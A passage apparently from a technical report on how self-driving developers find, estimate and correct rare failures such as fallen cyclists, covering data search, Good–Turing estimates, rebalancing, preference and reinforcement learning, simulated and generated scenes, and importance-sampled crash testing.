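The last step checks whether the failure is reproducible or just a single odd frame. Suppose the detector misses 2% of pedestrians overall, and Meteor retrieves 200 pedestrians who match the guess. If the guess were wrong and these were typical pedestrians, the detector would miss about four. If it misses 14, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

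However, a high loss does not prove that the guess is right. People with hidden legs may tend to be further away, and distance alone could explain the misses. Jiang and colleagues' distinction also applies here, since a class can have a high loss because its images contain too little information. A better test would compare pedestrians with and without visible legs at the same distance and in the same light. If the "most informative" clips are the most difficult ones, the loss will be high whatever the cause, so the detector should also be tested on a random sample of the retrieved clips.

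Meteor also needs correct labels to calculate the loss. If the automatic labelling software also missed the fallen rider, the detector's mistake would count as correct, and Meteor would have no failure to investigate.

Mobileye has published the method, the worked example with its queries, and some of the retrieved images. Its second example, about low obstacles that blend into the road, could also apply to a fallen rider. Only Mobileye's own statements support the claims that Meteor runs automatically across millions of hours of driving and rapidly improves performance. Neither of its two posts gives a threshold for accepting a guess, the share of guesses Meteor rejected, or a model's error rate before and after training on the clips.

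### Estimating what the search has not found

All these searches leave a developer wondering how many kinds of rare event are still missing from its collection. A method from wartime codebreaking gives a partial answer. According to *Good–Turing frequency estimation*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park while working on Enigma ciphers. If a developer has recorded $N$ events, and $N_1$ kinds of event have turned up exactly once, then

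$$P(\text{next event is of an unseen kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{N}$$

This is because we can treat an event drawn at random from the collection as the next one to arrive. Its kind is new to the rest of the collection only if it was the only example, which has probability $N_1/N$.

With 2,000 events and 140 kinds seen once, the estimated chance that the next event is of an unseen kind is 7%. The uncertainty depends partly on how many kinds were seen twice. If 60 were, the 95% range would be about 5.5% to 8.5%. At the made-up rate used earlier, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis meets one rare event a day, so an unseen kind would turn up about every two weeks.

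The result depends heavily on how engineers sort the events. The same 2,000 events could give any of these estimates:

| What counts as one kind | Kinds seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One of 11 broad categories | 0 | 0% |
| A scenario class, such as a rider lying in the lane | 140 | 7% |
| A scene with its exact road, weather and clothing | 2,000 | 100% |

An estimate of zero means little if the classes are too broad, because a category such as "cyclists" can contain thousands of different problems. Classes can also be too narrow, since no two events are quite the same. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, point out that it is always possible to find a new type of scenario on real roads. A sensible rule is to put two events in one class if the same correction would fix both. Engineers should settle the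 classes before counting, since merging a few afterwards can lower the estimate without making any car safer.

The formula also assumes that the next event comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, so an estimate from Phoenix in summer is of little use for Boston in winter. The estimate also leaves out events that the search cannot find. If the labelling software never recognises people lying down, both the collection and the estimate will miss fallen riders. A developer should therefore apply the formula to events from random samples or a fixed set of triggers, not to clips that engineers picked for training.

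### Koopman's heavy tail

The estimate differs sharply between the two imaginary vehicles that *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses to explain the heavy tail. Each vehicle meets 1,000 unsafe surprises in a billion miles of testing. For the vehicle with 100 kinds of surprise, each kind turns up about ten times and almost none turns up only once, so the estimate is close to zero. For the vehicle with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is about 99%.

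Real traffic probably lies between the two. If the frequency of each kind of event falls as a power $\beta$ of its rank, the chance that the next event is of an unseen kind falls roughly as $N^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$. Halving that chance from 7% would take four times as many events if $\beta$ is 2, or 8,000. With a heavier tail, where $\beta$ is 1.25, it would take 32 times as many, or 64,000. The 1,000 robotaxis, together meeting one event a day, would need 175 years to meet 64,000. Mobileye's 8 million vehicles, each driving 30 miles a day, would need about four weeks if their triggers caught every event.

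Koopman doubts that even very large collections will be enough. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop and then continue once the way is clear. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. A search for rare objects would find neither scene, because people, poles and stop signs are all common. Just 200 common elements can form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Local customs and events, such as Halloween or a street race, add more combinations, and the world keeps changing.

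Most of those combinations need no special response, and the Li Auto experiments suggest that models can sometimes combine skills they learned separately, so there are fewer failures than combinations. Koopman says developers do not have to catch every case, only enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks reaching that point will take at least a decade, if it is possible at all.

His 2018 summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, says that deriving classes of unusual situations from road data will help, which leaves a role for tools such as Meteor. It adds that a vehicle must also be able to detect a surprise as it happens and remain safe. To test Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's more hopeful view that the tail of rare situations can be listed, Mobileye could fix its classes in advance and publish each month how many events its cars had recorded and how many classes had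 appeared only once. If they are right, the ratio of classes seen only once to total events should fall towards zero as events accumulate.

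## Correcting the model on a rare failure

Engineers who have found 200 clips of fallen riders still have to work out why the car fails on them, because the cause determines whether retraining will help.

### Finding the cause

The car may not have detected the rider. It may have detected the rider but predicted that they would get up and walk away, or it may have predicted correctly and still chosen a bad path. Sometimes the model is right but a hand-written rule or a remote helper overrides it. For instance, a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus may have missed the flashing lights, or a helper may have wrongly told it to go.

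In a modular system, engineers can locate the fault by replacing one part's output with the correct answer and rerunning the scene. If the car stops once it receives the rider's true position, the fault was in perception. Ghosh and colleagues gave their planners the true position of every object in a work zone, so perception cannot explain the failures they found. An end-to-end model may have no list of objects to correct, but engineers can edit the recording, for example by making the rider's hidden legs visible, and check whether the model's output changes.

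| Cause | How it shows | Do more examples help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rider not detected | The car stops when given the rider's true position | Usually |
| Motion misjudged | The position is right but the predicted path is wrong | Usually |
| Wrong action | The car drives on despite correct positions and predictions | Yes, if they show a good response |
| Too little sensor data | People cannot make out the rider in the recording either | No, the car needs better sensors or a lower speed |
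| Wrong labels | The stored answer calls the rider debris | No, not until someone corrects the labels |
| Rule or remote helper | The model's own output was right | No, the rule or the helper's instructions have to change |

In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) also distinguish situations that hardly appear in the training data from those that do appear but that a model trained by imitation still cannot handle. More recordings help with the first kind, but the second may need a larger model or a training method that goes beyond imitation.

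### Deciding what the car should have done

If the car failed to detect the rider, the correct label is clear, and an annotator can draw a box around the person. Labelling software can often do this more cheaply by using later frames. If the rider eventually stands up, the software can track the person back to the frames where they looked like debris and label those too.

Actions are harder to label because the recording shows only one of several safe choices. Labeling software that uses the whole recording might also make the car swerve before anyone could have seen the rider, which a model cannot learn to do from its camera images. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) avoids this by keeping the car on its original path until 0.6 seconds after the danger becomes observable. Dropping this restriction made no measurable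 difference to the planner trained on the results, so labels that rely on hindsight may do less harm than expected, at least in these scenes.

Another option is to rank several actions instead of naming one as correct. Waymo's raters did this when they scored possible paths for its public dataset. A takeover also supplies a ranking, since the human's action was presumably better than the model's. Liu and colleagues had software score every path their model proposed, using a standard formula:

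$$\text{score}=N\times D\times\frac{5T+5P+2C}{12}$$

Here $N$ measures avoiding collisions, $D$ staying on the drivable area, $T$ keeping a safe time gap before a possible collision, $P$ progress and $C$ comfort, each between 0 and 1. If a car brakes hard for the rider and gets $T=1$, $P=0.6$ and $C=0$, it scores 0.67. Steering smoothly around the rider, with $P=0.9$ and $C=1$, scores 0.96, and driving on and hitting the rider scores 0. The model can therefore learn that both safe responses are much better than driving on, though which of the two scores higher depends on the weights in the formula.

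### Giving rare clips more weight

The simplest correction is oversampling, where the training program draws clips of fallen riders more often. Reweighting multiplies the loss on those clips instead, which has the same effect on average.

Suppose ten clips in an archive of 10 million show a fallen rider, and engineers raise the share of these clips in the training draws from one in a million to one in a thousand. In every 10 million draws, the program will then pick a fallen rider 10,000 times. If it has only the original ten clips, it will draw each one 1,000 times, and the model may memorise them. With 1,000 different clips, it would draw each one ten times.

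The engineers can cancel the change in frequency by weighting the loss. If $p$ is the natural share of fallen riders and $q$ their share in training, the weights are

$$w_{\text{rider}}=\frac{p}{q}=\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-3}}=0.001,\qquad w_{\text{other}}=\frac{1-p}{1-q}\approx 1.001$$

These weights return the average loss and the probabilities the model learns to what they would be on natural data. But each rider clip then counts for a thousandth as much, so the riders' total influence on training is back to one in a million. That removes the main benefit of oversampling, including the gain in signal over noise that Mobileye's argument relies on, and leaves only the benefit of more varied clips.

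Leaving the weights out keeps the extra influence but makes the model assign far too high a probability to fallen riders. Its odds of a rider versus something harmless rise by a factor of about 1,000. The table shows the effect for a kind of dark, low shape that turns out to be a rider one time in 10,000.

| Weight on rider clips | Riders' effective share of training | Model's estimate that the shape is a rider |
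|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.03 | about 1 in 33,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

A car that brakes whenever the estimate exceeds 5% would ignore the shape in the first two cases and brake in the third. In the third case, it would brake for about 10,000 harmless objects of that shape for every real rider. If the model outputs probabilities, engineers can divide the odds by about 1,000 after training and then choose a braking threshold. An end-to-end model that outputs only a path has no probability to correct, so it makes more sense to oversample harmless lookalikes, such as bags and tarpaulins, along with the riders.

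Engineers may also leave out the weights on purpose. They then in effect treat an error on a fallen rider as 1,000 times as serious as an ordinary error, which is easy to defend when the ordinary error is a slightly late lane change.

Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025), in *FlowDrive*, tested oversampling on nuPlan, a public driving dataset with a similar imbalance. A million of its scenes might include about 350,000 of a stationary car but only one of a certain kind of lane change behind another vehicle. The researchers gave each scene type $s$, with share $f_s$, a weight of

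$$w_s=\frac{1}{f_s+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. This lowered the planner's score on a standard simulated test from 81.91 to 80.08 out of 100. Grouping the recordings by the car's movement instead, into 20 clusters, raised it to 85.37. The scene types had been a poor guide to what was rare, because weighting by them also boosted some movements that were already common.

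The movement-based weights also raised the score on difficult scenes, from 69.46 to 73.09 on one set and from 31.42 to 36.96 on a test with situations such as pedestrians suddenly stepping out. The results are good evidence that rebalancing does not have to harm ordinary driving. However, 20 clusters are too coarse to single out fallen riders. Braking for a rider may look much like braking for a red light, so both could land in the same cluster.

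### Training on the worst class

Engineers can also let the model's errors set the weights. Worst-group training minimises the average loss in whichever class currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\max_s L_s(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $L_s$ is its average loss on class $s$. In practice, the program might multiply each class's share of the training draws by $e^{\eta L_s}$ after each round, where $\eta$ sets how quickly the shares change. Fallen riders then get more attention for as long as the model does badly on them, however rare they are.

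The method needs a list of classes, and it can keep focusing on a class that training cannot improve. Suppose the loss is 3 for pedestrians in dense fog, where the cameras record almost nothing, and 2 for fallen riders, where training could reduce it to 0.2. The program would keep focusing training on the fog class. Engineers can avoid this by estimating the lowest achievable loss for each class and ranking classes by how far their current loss exceeds it.

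Classical boosting doesn't need classes because it focuses on the individual examples that the model misclassifies. In AdaBoost, its best-known form, each round adds a simple model and increases the weight of the examples it misclassified. If the weighted error rate is 30% in every round, a misclassified example's weight grows each time by a factor of $0.7/0.3\approx 2.3$ relative to that of a correctly classified one. An example misclassified in ten rounds then has about 4,800 times the weight of one classified correctly in all ten.

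If an annotator labels a cardboard box as a person, a good model will keep classifying it as a box. Boosting counts this as an error each time and gives the box more weight, until the model learns the wrong label. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a single such label can make boosting fail, which is a serious problem when software produces most of the labels. Boosting is also limited to the training set, which may contain too few variations of a rare scene.

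Their alternative, scenario boosting, looks for the class with the largest average error:

$$\min_\theta\max_{s\in\mathcal S}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for recording $x$, $y$ is the correct answer, and $G(s)$ supplies variations of scenario $s$, taken from the archive or generated by software. The formula resembles worst-group training but doesn't require a list of classes in advance. Meteor proposes the classes, and once training has reduced the error on one, it looks for another.

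Averaging the loss over each class protects against isolated labelling mistakes. If ordinary clips have a loss of 0.1 and a mislabelled box has a loss of 10, boosting gives the box extra weight. In a class of 200 clips, the box raises the average only to 0.15, well below an average of 2 for fallen riders. But averaging gives no protection if the labelling software makes the same mistake on every clip in a class.

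Scenario boosting also does not account for how often a class occurs or how much harm it causes. It could prioritize a scene that one car encounters in a century over a scene with a slightly smaller error that injures someone every month. Mobileye excludes what it calls black swans, combinations of rare conditions that are unlikely to recur, but a great many classes remain. Multiplying each class's loss by an estimate of its frequency and severity would be sensible.

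### Learning from preferences and rewards

Weighting changes how often the model trains on a situation, but the model still learns to copy one recorded action. Preference training instead uses a pair of actions, one better than the other. *CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) obtained such pairs from failures in a driving simulator.

They started with a vision-language model, trained it on questions and answers about driving, and let it drive in the simulator. When it crashed or got stuck, they replayed the scene for a human driver in a virtual-reality headset, who took over when the situation became dangerous. The human's action became the preferred answer $y^+$ for scene $x$, and the model's own action became the rejected answer $y^-$. If $g(x,y)$ is the score that the model gives an action, the probability that it prefers the human's is

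$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(g(x,y^+)-g(x,y^-))}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference in scores counts. Training minimises $-\log P$. If both actions have the same score, $P$ is 50%. With $\beta=1$ and a lead of 2 for the human's action, it is 88%. Developers can add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits damage to its other skills.

In one scene, a pedestrian ran out from roadside bushes. The human had slowed down at the bushes before the pedestrian appeared. In a different simulator, the trained model also slowed where its view of the roadside was blocked, and it avoided a pedestrian who ran out in front of a stopped car. The Santa Monica street required the same kind of foresight. However, the human was watching a scene that had already gone wrong once, so they may have been more careful than an ordinary driver.

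The corrected model's driving score rose from 53.26 to 72.18 out of 100, and the share of scenes it completed successfully rose from 20% to 50%. Fang and colleagues say this is better than earlier methods, but they tested their model on a small subset called Dev10 and took most of the competing results from the full benchmark. If Dev10 contains ten scenes, as its name suggests, the model went from two successes to five. They did not measure ordinary driving separately, so we can't tell whether the correction made it worse.

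Reinforcement learning goes further and can discover responses that no human recorded. The model tries different actions, usually in simulation, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C_t\Big]\le\delta$$

The policy $\pi$ is how the model chooses actions, $R_t$ is the reward at time $t$, such as for progress, and $C_t$ is the cost, such as for a collision. The factor $\gamma$ makes later events count for less, and $\delta$ limits the total cost. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) notes that choosing good rewards is difficult. If the cost assigned to collisions is too high and the reward for progress is too low, the best policy is to stay parked.

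Liu and colleagues measured a milder form of this problem. They ranked 100,000 training clips by how badly their model drove, how poorly it perceived the scene and how uncertain it was. They then used reinforcement learning on the hardest 1% to train small add-ons, leaving the original model unchanged.

| Training on hard clips | Collision avoidance | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 81.8 | 87.0 |
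| Reinforcement learning only | 99.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 |
| With imitation learning as well | 98.7 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| With a fallback to the original model as well | 99.0 | 86.8 | 91.6 |

Reinforcement learning alone made the car safer but slower. Continuing to copy human drivers restored its progress, and the fallback improved it further by using the original model in scenes that seemed outside the add-ons' specialty. Training on only the roughly 500 clips where the original model had scored zero worked about as well (91.2) as training on the much larger set of the hardest 10% (90.9). The recorded traffic in this test did not react to the car, so the scores give little evidence of how other drivers would respond to it.

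### Memorising, forgetting and braking for nothing

A model that has memorised its training clips makes almost no errors on them but still fails on new riders. Engineers can detect this by testing the model on whole accidents kept out of training, because neighbouring frames of one accident are nearly identical. *M4World* (2026) describes the problem in a model that generates driving videos, where some rare objects appear in fewer than five clips. Retraining all the model's weights could make its output less varied, even when the training data mixed these clips equally with ordinary ones.

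Retraining can also cause a model to lose skills it already had, which researchers call forgetting. The average may hide this. If a correction fixes 50 out of 10,000 test scenes and breaks 40 others, the average improves. Liu and colleagues therefore also count the share of scenes that got worse:

$$\text{forgetting rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[M_i^{\text{after}}<M_i^{\text{before}}\big]$$

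where $M_i$ is the score on scene $i$ and the bracket counts as 1 if the score fell. Their full method had a forgetting rate 41% lower than reinforcement learning applied to all the planner's weights. Some scores change whenever a model is retrained, so engineers should also measure the rate for a model retrained without the correction.

Forgetting is a particular problem for developers who rely on a model's broad knowledge to handle rare scenes. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, trained a small vision-language model on driving data, then tested it on 1,000 images of rare scenes. Its score on traffic questions rose from 28.7 to 35.4, but its recall of noteworthy objects, such as animals and debris, fell from 36.8 to 23.6. Training only a small add-on lowered recall to 23.8 and the traffic score to 22.3. Using several add-ons, with software choosing among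 them for each scene, raised the traffic score to 41.0, and recall fell only to 29.0.

These figures may exaggerate the loss. Another language model judged recall from written descriptions, so a model that had learned to give shorter answers would score lower even if it still recognised every object. But *MindDrive* (2025) reports a similar problem in simulated driving. Its model did best after two rounds of reinforcement learning, and with further training its success rate fell from 55.09% to 45.12%. The researchers attribute the drop to forgetting. Stopping early is an easy precaution if engineers test old skills after every round.

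A correction can also make the car too cautious. The 2026 study on generating dangerous scenes measured this by testing the planner on both each dangerous scene and its harmless original, where, for example, the car ahead doesn't brake suddenly. The researchers retrained an existing planner on its old data plus new scenes, which made up a ninth of the total.

| Scenes added | Failures in dangerous scenes | Failures in harmless originals | Change in distance covered in harmless originals |
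|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 5.4% | – |
| Harmless originals | 40.5% | 4.9% | +1.3 points |
| Dangerous scenes | 34.0% | 3.3% | −1.1 points |
| Dangerous scenes, with the car keeping a 1.5-second gap | 26.7% | 1.8% | −3.7 points |
| The same, with harder braking by the car ahead | 24.2% | 1.8% | −4.2 points |

The last column gives distance as a percentage of what the recorded driver covered. Most of the improvement came from changing the correct answer so that the car kept a longer gap, which also slowed it down when nothing was wrong. Losing about 4% of distance seems reasonable given how many failures it prevented. The first row makes the gain look larger than it is, because the researchers picked test scenes that the original planner or the one retrained without new scenes had failed or nearly failed. The comparison among the three versions trained on dangerous scenes does not have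 this problem.

Hard braking in the harmless scenes stayed below 1% throughout, so a developer who counted only sudden stops would have missed the slowdown. A test for fallen riders should include harmless scenes with bags, tarpaulins and shadows on the road, because a car that had learned to brake for every dark shape would pass a test that contained only riders.

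## Using generated and simulated rare cases

Training a self-driving car to handle fallen riders requires many different clips of them, and staging more with real people in front of moving cars is too dangerous. A developer can instead vary the clips it has, reconstruct a real scene so that a car can drive through it differently, or use software to generate a new one. Generated scenes offer the most variety, but also the most room for software error.

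| Method | What comes from the real world | What the software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a recording | Everything except the edit | A rider, rain or darkness |
| Rebuilding a scene | The road, objects and movements in one video | Views from where the camera never was, and other drivers' reactions |
| Generating with a world model | Perhaps a first image or a road layout | Every frame after that |
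| Searching a simulator | Traffic data that engineers used to build it | The dangerous situation |

### Editing and rebuilding recordings

An engineer can edit a recording by placing an image of a fallen rider in a clip of an empty lane. Software scales the rider to the right distance, matches the light, adds a shadow and hides any part of the rider that a car in front would block. For a car with lidar, it also has to change the points from laser pulses that the rider's body would have reflected. The software sets the rider's position, so nobody has to draw the label. But the recorded driver kept going because the lane was empty. A planner that copied this driver would learn to run the rider over, so engineers have to supply a new action.

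Changing the weather causes a similar problem. Software can make a dry road look snowy in a clip of a driver braking for a rider, but the car still stops as it did on dry asphalt. Braking from 30 miles an hour takes roughly 13 metres on dry asphalt and about 45 on packed snow, so a model that copied the edited clip would brake far too late on snow.

Edits can also leave traces that the model learns to rely on. If every inserted rider has slightly blurred edges, the model may learn to detect the blur and still miss real riders. Inserting bags and tarpaulins with the same software gives them the same blur, so the model can't use it to identify riders.

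Mobileye's search tool, Meteor, can retrieve only variations of a failure that the company's cars have already recorded. Mobileye generates other variations with a simulator called Genario. Once Meteor has confirmed a recurring failure, Genario recreates it as a synthetic scene and varies the obstacle's shape, size and position, the road layout, the light and the weather. Mobileye says Genario extends real data rather than replacing it, but gives no test results for it.

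An edited clip still shows the road only from where the original car drove. If the model swerves, the simulator needs to show the view from the next lane, so engineers have to rebuild the scene in three dimensions. Ghosh and colleagues did this for their work-zone test, Dash2Sim, using ordinary dashcam videos:

1. They retrieved Google Street View images from nearby, which come with known positions.
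2. Software matched features in those images to the dashcam frames and worked out where the camera had been. Video from one moving camera cannot distinguish a small, near scene from a large, distant one, and the Street View positions settle the scale.
3. Other software detected and tracked vehicles, cones and barrels, and placed them in three dimensions using estimated depth.
4. The researchers aligned the result with a map from OpenStreetMap and loaded it into a driving simulator.
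5. They replayed the human driver's route. The drivers had all got through without causing an incident, so a low score probably meant an error in the reconstruction or the map.

Of 4,244 reconstructed scenes, 2,201 passed the last step with a score above 90. On a public dataset with known camera positions, the median error in the car's position was no more than 10 centimetres. But a whole scene could still be 3 to 9 metres out of place on the map, which is enough to put a car in the wrong lane. The replay is meant to catch such errors, but it may also discard good scenes that are unusually hard, since replayed human driving from a standard set of difficult scenes averages only 85.

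Dash2Sim tested only planners. Testing whether a car would recognise a fallen rider requires a simulator that can also produce images of the scene. A common technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small translucent blobs that software can draw from any nearby viewpoint. Adding the depth Ghosh and colleagues had recovered improved these images by up to 19% on measures of visual quality.

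### Inventing scenes with a world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will continue. If $x_{\le t}$ stands for the frames so far and $a_t$ for the car's next action, the model draws the next frame from a learned distribution:

$$x_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t},\,a_t)$$

The driving software reacts to each new frame, and the world model uses that action to generate the next one, so this can serve as a closed-loop test.

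Waymo (2026) announced such a model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene by specifying how the car drives, rearranging the road and its users, or typing a request such as "snow" (Response.jp, *Waymo、グーグル・ディープマインドと共同開発の自動運転シミュレーション発表…竜巻や象との遭遇も再現*, 2026). Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded neighbourhood with floating furniture. The model can also turn a phone or dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

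Gaussian splats break down when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route. A world model can fill in what the camera never saw, but the result is a guess. Each generated frame becomes the input for the next, so small errors can build up. Response.jp reports that longer simulations are harder to keep stable.

### Searching for situations that cause a crash

A simulator with realistic traffic mostly produces uneventful trips, as real roads do, but engineers can make it search for dangerous situations. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) scores each simulated trip by the shortest time to collision during the trip. If one trip comes within 0.8 seconds of a collision and another never comes within six seconds, situations like those in the first are more likely to produce a crash, even though neither trip ended in one. The search therefore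 shifts towards situations like those in the first trip and repeats.

A search that rewards any crash will also find crashes that nobody could have avoided. If a rider falls two metres in front of a car doing 30 miles an hour, neither braking nor steering can prevent the crash, and training on the scene may only teach the car to drive very slowly everywhere. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compared training on three kinds of scene. The crash rate was 18.7% after training on recorded scenes, 16.0% after hostile scenes, and 14.8% after hostile scenes that a driver could still survive. The 1.2-point difference between the last two is smaller than the reported variation of 2.6 points, so it may be due to chance. Training on the survivable scenes also brought the crash rate below 16% in 27% fewer steps.

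### The curse of rarity

The case for producing dangerous scenes artificially can be made mathematically. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that each dangerous event is so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most recordings contain almost no information about the danger. They see this, rather than whether the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail, as the main difficulty. The problem gets worse as cars improve, because safer cars record fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

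At each training step, a program averages the corrections suggested by a batch of examples. Suppose dangerous examples make up a share $p$ of the data, and ordinary examples suggest corrections that cancel out on average. The ordinary examples then add nothing but noise. Under a further assumption, that corrections from both kinds are typically the same size, Liu and Feng prove that

$$\frac{\text{variance using all examples}}{\text{variance using only dangerous ones}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}$$

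If one example in a million is dangerous, using all the examples makes the variance at least a million times larger than using only the dangerous ones. Liu and Feng say that the variance grows exponentially with rarity, which they define as $-\log_{10}p$, where $p$ is the share of dangerous examples. This means the variance grows in inverse proportion to $p$. The mechanism resembles the one in Mobileye's argument.

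The two assumptions do not fit a driving model very well. Early in training, ordinary clips teach the model to stay in its lane, so their corrections do not cancel. Later they may nearly cancel, but by then the model makes larger errors on the dangerous clips, which produce larger corrections. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold strictly. Even so, the bound is more useful for explaining why rare examples get lost than for predicting how much data a developer needs.

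They also point out that methods for rebalancing data usually handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to one, while imbalances in driving data often exceed a million to one. They suggest three remedies: more collected or generated data on rare events; models that generalise and reason better; and measures that make dangerous situations less frequent, such as roadside sensors that detect what a car's own sensors cannot and send it that information.

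The shape of the tail matters a great deal when the goal is to find every kind of failure, as Koopman's two imaginary vehicles show. It doesn't matter for learning to handle fallen riders, because the only relevant frequency is how often fallen riders occur.

### Correcting for artificial danger

Liu and Feng had already worked on the data remedy with others in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The team trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for the car under test. Their simulator starts with traffic that behaves like recorded human traffic. Every tenth of a second, a neural network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle will make a hostile move, such as cutting in. All the other vehicles keep driving normally.

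The curse of rarity also affects training the network that controls the traffic, because in most moments no move could cause a crash. The researchers therefore trained it only on the critical moments. In a simpler experiment, where the goal was just to cause as many crashes as possible, this meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining steps, but failed to learn when trained on all of them.

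Hostile traffic makes a car look far more dangerous than it is, so the researchers use importance sampling to correct the crash rate. They weight each crash by the probability of its trip in normal traffic divided by its probability in the simulator, so a crash counts for less if the simulator has made its situation more common. If $P(x)$ is the probability of trip $x$ in normal traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, the estimate from $n$ trips is

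$$\hat P(\text{crash})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{crash}_i]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one real trip in 100,000, and the simulator makes it happen on one in ten. Each cut-in trip then has a weight of $10^{-5}/0.1=10^{-4}$. In 1,000 simulated trips there are 100 cut-ins, and the car crashes in 20 of them. The raw crash rate is 2%. The corrected rate is

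$$\frac{20\times10^{-4}}{1{,}000}=2\times10^{-6}$$

or two crashes in a million trips. In normal traffic it would take 10 million trips to see 20 crashes, so the simulator is 10,000 times as fast.

The estimate is this precise only if the crashes come from the danger the simulator has added. A trip without a cut-in has a weight of about 1.1, so one crash on such a trip would add 0.0011 to the estimate, about 550 times as much as the 20 cut-in crashes together. If the simulator cannot produce a situation, running it longer will not add that situation's crashes to the estimate.

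Feng and colleagues counted how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Normal traffic | Hostile traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 kilometres, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
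| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, hostile traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as frequent but reduced the number of tests needed only 2,100-fold, probably because the crashes had unequal weights and a few of them dominated the estimate. The corrected crash rate agreed with the rate from 234 million simulated trips in normal traffic on the same highway. The much larger speed-ups on the test tracks have not been checked this way, because driving a real car through 25 million comparison tests is impractical.

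The traffic on the tracks was virtual, but the car's steering, brakes and tyres were real. The method covered only the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road, so it can show how often a car crashes after a sudden cut-in, but not how often the car mistakes a fallen rider for debris.

### Training on generated views: OpenLongTail

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Alpamayo R1, NVIDIA's reasoning model, to test whether generated data can replace real data in training. The model needs images from four cameras, but a dashcam video of a rare event has only one view, so the software creates the others. It estimates the camera's path and the depth of the scene, shifts the visible parts of the front view to where a side camera would see them, and uses a video generator to fill in the rest.

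In the generated training clips, only the left and right views are synthetic. The front view is real and the zoomed-in view is cropped from it, so the software did not have to generate the rare event.

The researchers first trained the model further on 10,000 random driving clips. In other runs, they added rare clips from NVIDIA's public dataset, either with all the real camera views or with generated side views. Their settings list about 12,250 examples per pass, which suggests roughly 2,250 rare clips on top of the 10,000 random ones. Two more runs also included rare clips from Waymo's public dataset. They tested each model's driving in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that renders camera images from reconstructed real scenes. Each cell below gives the driving score, where higher is better, and the share of scenes with a collision.

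| Model and added training data | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo R1, nothing added | 0.457, 71.4% | 0.534, 50% | 0.575, 50% | 0.683, 50% | 0.534, 58.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, nothing added | 0.469, 75% | 0.347, 100% | 0.517, 33.3% | 0.731, 50% | 0.501, 61.1% |
| R1, random clips | 0.659, 25% | 0.670, 0% | 0.733, 0% | 0.936, 0% | 0.716, 11.1% |
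| R1, random and real NVIDIA clips | 0.743, 0% | 0.688, 0% | 0.758, 0% | 0.938, 0% | 0.764, 0% |
| R1, random and generated NVIDIA clips | 0.747, 0% | 0.662, 0% | 0.717, 0% | 0.935, 0% | 0.748, 0% |
| As above but real, plus real Waymo clips | 0.691, 12.5% | 0.691, 0% | 0.735, 0% | 0.958, 0% | 0.736, 5.6% |
| As above but generated, plus generated Waymo clips | 0.699, 12.5% | 0.689, 0% | 0.765, 0% | 0.950, 0% | 0.748, 5.6% |

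The generated NVIDIA clips came close to the real ones on the average score and matched them on collisions. But most of the improvement over the original model came from the random clips, which raised the score by 0.182. Adding real rare clips raised it by another 0.048, and adding generated ones instead raised it by 0.032. The runs with rare clips also had more data in total. A run with the same number of extra random clips would show whether the rarity of the added clips mattered.

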